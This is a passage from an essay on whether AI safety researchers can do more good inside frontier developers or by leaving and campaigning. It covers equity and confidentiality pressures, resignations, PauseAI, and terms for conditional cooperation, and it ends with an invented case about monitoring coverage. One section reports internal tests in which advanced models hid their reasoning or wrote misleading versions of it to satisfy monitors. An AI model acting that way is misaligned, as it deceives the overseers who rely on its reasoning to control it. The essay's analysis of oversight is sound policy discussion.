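One reader of the essay, drawing on experience at Google, doubted that any useful safeguard leaves everyone else's work untouched, since even asking another team for information interrupts that team, though he said reading logs afterwards might be manageable. He also thought the ten would get nearer 0.3% of the computing power than 3%, but believed they could do useful work with that. Another reader pointed out that a company tired of complaints could stop hiring people who worry about misalignment, or move its most advanced project to a small trusted team.

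OpenAI's experience offers evidence both for and against joining a company. OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were worried, so insiders can evidently change a company's decision even when that is expensive. But if monitoring takes 20% as much computing power as the work it covers, as OpenAI reports, a team with 3% of a company's computing power could monitor work that uses only 15% of it. The team would have to leave the rest unmonitored or find a method that uses less computing power.

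### What does an insider give up?

Money is the most obvious problem. Anthropic and OpenAI pay staff partly in shares, so an employee who thinks her company should slow down may be poorer if it does (although Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its November delay). The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, but he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. When the Stanford political scientist Robert Reich asked in November why he hadn't given those up, Coxon agreed that they were "blood money" but said he liked the money, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*.

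Confidentiality matters more in an emergency. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and threatened to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. It dropped the practice after journalists published the terms. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", according to Semafor's *AI workers warn that companies are silencing their concerns* (2024). California's Senate Bill 53 now protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the gravest risks. A developer can't punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. The law doesn't give them the same protection if they go to a journalist.

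Gradual changes of view are harder to detect. Samuel Marks, who leads a team on overseeing models at Anthropic, wrote in September that the company's more senior employees were more concerned than its junior ones, the opposite of what one might expect after years of drawing a salary from a developer. That could mean that experience increases worry, or that a company that hires people for being worried also promotes them faster.

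Coxon described a subtler change to Axios, saying that Anthropic's staff sometimes seemed to feel an "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped them justify pushing ahead. In the 2013 race model, this would count as a rise in enmity. An employee who still believes that AI might kill everyone can help train the next model because she has come to think that a rival's would be worse.

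An insider may also end up doing capabilities research. Safety work can itself advance capabilities, and a manager can move a good engineer to a product launch and be slow to return her to safety work. Staff can also move the other way, as when Anthropic transferred more than 100 people to safety work in November.

Nobody seems to have tracked safety researchers' careers systematically, so it is hard to say how often these pressures drive people out. In June 2025, Axios counted at least ten people, some of them senior managers, who had left leading AI companies over serious worries about the technology, according to the Russian outlet Холод's *СМИ* (2025). In February 2026, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that an OpenAI researcher had left over ethical concerns and an Anthropic researcher had left partly to write poetry. Such counts probably miss most people who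 leave. Shlegeris has talked to many people who left because they thought their company too careless, and most hadn't directly criticised it afterwards. They had mainly found the company an unpleasant place to work and expected to do better research elsewhere.

### What did leaving achieve?

Eleven days after Jan Leike publicly criticised OpenAI as he left in May 2024, the company announced a new board safety committee, with Altman as a member. Leike announced the same day that he was joining Anthropic to continue his research. OpenAI didn't bring back his team, so his departure mostly moved a good safety researcher from one developer to another. Former staff had more success that month in challenging the agreements that stopped them from criticising the company. They had documents as evidence and a specific demand that OpenAI could meet at once.

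Coxon had spent three years on training research at OpenAI and Anthropic. His resignation therefore took away a little capabilities research, whereas a safety researcher's would have taken away safety research. He announced it on X on 8 September and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes his view that OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped what was at stake for civilisation. Anthropic's staff understood it well, he wrote, but were "locked in a race to get there first". He asked other researchers to consider demanding different conditions.

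Two senior colleagues publicly supported him and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Marks wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour. These two posts may be better evidence than the resignation, because solving the problem is Hubinger's and Marks's job.

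Coxon's post also reached a large audience, with more than 115 million views by the following evening. Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Amodei published his first essay on pacing four days after the resignation, but he had already signed the July staff letter, so the timing doesn't show that Coxon persuaded him. Anthropic told WIRED that it had consistently acknowledged AI's dangers as well as its benefits, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

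Coxon hadn't accused Anthropic of breaking a particular promise. He told Axios that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared the race would make it do so later. That was a good reason to leave, but it gave Anthropic nothing specific to fix. By November, Coxon was no longer sure he had been right to leave. He thought he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research, and he didn't rule out returning to a developer.

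### Can staff stay and speak?

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in another *Scoop* for Axios on a wider dispute inside Anthropic and OpenAI. More than two dozen sources described unreleased models that were far more powerful than anything on sale and that staff had found difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning, or written a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

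Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some thought researchers could still fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety. Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how common these views are among thousands of staff, and outsiders can't repeat the tests.

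OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us". It also warned that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, as the attack on Hugging Face had already shown. This mattered because some people in the debate wanted to keep future models internal.

Leaks can reach people who have powers that staff lack. Two members of Congress reacted to internal tests that they would probably never have heard about if no insider had talked. Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear directly from the worried employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until next year before acting.

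### The campaigners' case

PauseAI, a volunteer movement founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful models until developers can do it safely. Many insiders accept its premises that no company can stop the race alone and that nobody has a reliable method of alignment. If the risk is anywhere near Hubinger's estimate, one more safeguard at one developer matters much less than a rule that binds all of them. Campaigners also worry that researchers who depend on developers for models and computing power will find it hard to oppose them.

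A researcher who accepts PauseAI's argument should probably spend her time on politics, because refusing to work for a developer won't achieve much by itself. If she turns down a job, the company can hire someone who doesn't believe in the danger, whereas a treaty would bind them both.

Campaigners can also examine things that employees rarely see, such as lobbying. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a New York legislator complaining that tech companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. An alignment researcher probably doesn't know what her employer's lobbyists said last week, but a campaigner can make it her job to find out.

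PauseAI's campaign over the late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro is an example of this work. The group protested outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025, and in August its British branch published an open letter in which sixty parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google maintained that it had kept them. The complaint relied on a public promise and two dates, so a politician with no technical training could follow it.

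### Do campaigners help the people inside?

A campaign might hurt careful companies most, as Alexander feared, and make managers distrust any employee who raises the same worries as the protesters. Or it might help that employee, because an executive facing demands for a ban may be relieved to hear from someone who only wants a monitor. Sociologists call this benefit a positive radical flank effect.

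Other movements provide some evidence that radical groups can increase support for moderate ones. Herbert Haines found that outside donations to moderate American civil rights organisations rose in the 1960s as radical groups became more prominent. In experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that people supported a moderate group more if they had also read about a group in the same movement that used radical tactics. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the British public before and after Just Stop Oil blocked a motorway around London in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group.

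Radical tactics can also damage a cause. Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in 2020 that extreme protests, such as blocking a road, reduced support for the movements behind them. Omar Wasow studied black-led protests in the 1960s and linked peaceful ones to Democratic gains and violent ones to Republican gains.

These studies measured donations, opinions and votes, which may not predict how a manager treats a worried employee. Friends of the Earth doesn't work inside oil companies, but a safety researcher at a developer needs her employer's trust to see its internal work. A company that suspects its staff of passing information to campaigners can restrict their access. Campaigners probably help insiders most when they demand something specific and can make their case without confidential information, as PauseAI did over Gemini.

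### A working rule for conditional cooperation

Conditional cooperation needs written terms and a plan for what happens if the company breaks them. When it breaks one, the researcher stops vouching for it, and if it doesn't repair the breach by an agreed date, she leaves. The terms should cover at least these points:

- Publication: she can publish safety findings after a fixed delay, such as 60 days. The company can remove trade secrets but can't change her conclusions, and she can tell readers that something is missing.
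- Checkable commitments: nobody can show that a company has broken a promise to "take monitoring seriously". A promise to monitor 95% of its agents' work, and to show an outside evaluator the records every month, is much easier to check.
- Freedom to leave and speak: she doesn't promise never to criticise the company, and she keeps the shares she has earned if she does. She can raise a safety concern with a named outside body without asking a manager.

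A junior employee may not have the bargaining power to get all these terms, but she can still ask which ones the company already gives its staff and learn something about the company from the answer. Applicants can also ask for more as a group than they can individually.

Some breaches, such as publishing a report two weeks late, warrant only a complaint. If a company openly changes a commitment and explains why, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, the researcher should ask whether she would have joined on the new terms. She should stop cooperating if the company deceives its outside checkers, punishes someone for reporting a danger, or removes the means of checking. After that, she has little reason to believe that the company is keeping its other commitments.

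A safety researcher doesn't always have to leave at once. An employee can refuse to sign risk reports or let the company use her name while she keeps a monitor running. Keeping it running matters most at a company like the one Shlegeris imagines, where she may be one of only ten people willing to do it. An outside evaluator has less reason to stay, because an inspection the company can rig mainly gives the public false comfort.

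### Will the company believe the threat?

Suppose a company would gain 10 by breaking a term of its agreement with a researcher, but would lose 30 if she publicly left. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that she would leave over the breach, its expected loss is 6, so it breaks the term. If it thinks the chance is 50%, its expected loss is 15, so it keeps the term. The threat of her leaving deters the company once it puts the chance above one third.

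The company also has to believe that she will stay if it keeps its commitments. If it thinks there is a 40% chance she will leave anyway, a breach that raises the chance to 50% adds only 3 to its expected loss. A researcher who seems certain to quit therefore has as little influence as one who would never quit.

In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's about 770 employees said they might move to Microsoft unless the board brought back Altman, whom it had just fired. The threat was credible because Microsoft had jobs ready for them, and it worked. Altman returned within days. The dispute was over who should run the company, but safety staff could use the same method if they had a specific demand and somewhere else to go. Such a threat is more believable from employees who have savings and less believable from those who would lose shares by leaving.

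Coxon thinks the companies give "lip service to slowing down" only because they fear a mass exodus of staff. If he is right, employees already have some power over the companies, but they are settling for words when they could ask for something they can verify.

### An invented case

Halden, an invented developer, is rushing to catch up with the leaders. It has eight safety staff and offers a researcher called Marta a job monitoring its internal coding agents. She asks for the terms above, including 95% coverage, monthly records for an outside evaluator, and a 14-day deadline for fixing any shortfall. Halden wants her to wait 90 days, rather than 60, before she can publish. She accepts because the extra month wouldn't let Halden hide anything permanently.

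In Marta's fifth month, engineers preparing for a launch turn off the monitor for their busiest agents because it slows them down. Monitoring coverage falls to 70%. Marta tells her manager in writing and offers to check those agents' logs overnight instead, which wouldn't delay anyone. Halden agrees on the ninth day and coverage recovers. The evaluator sees the shortfall in that month's records. Marta stays because Halden didn't hide the breach and fixed it in time.

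Three months later, coverage falls to 60%. This time a vice-president decides to count only agents with internet access, and reports 96% to the evaluator without mentioning the change. Marta refuses to sign the risk report. She asks Halden to correct the figure within 14 days and says she will resign if it doesn't. Her manager knows that she has savings and another offer, and that she stayed after the first breach, so he has reason to believe that she will leave if Halden doesn't correct the figure and stay if it does.

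Halden still refuses. Marta tells the evaluator how the definition changed, as her contract allows, and spends her last days at the company teaching her colleagues to run the monitor. Losing her will hurt Halden, and if nobody else could have run the monitor, she might reasonably have stayed without signing anything. But if she had signed the report and kept quiet, the evaluator would have kept telling the public that Halden was monitoring 96% of its agents' work.
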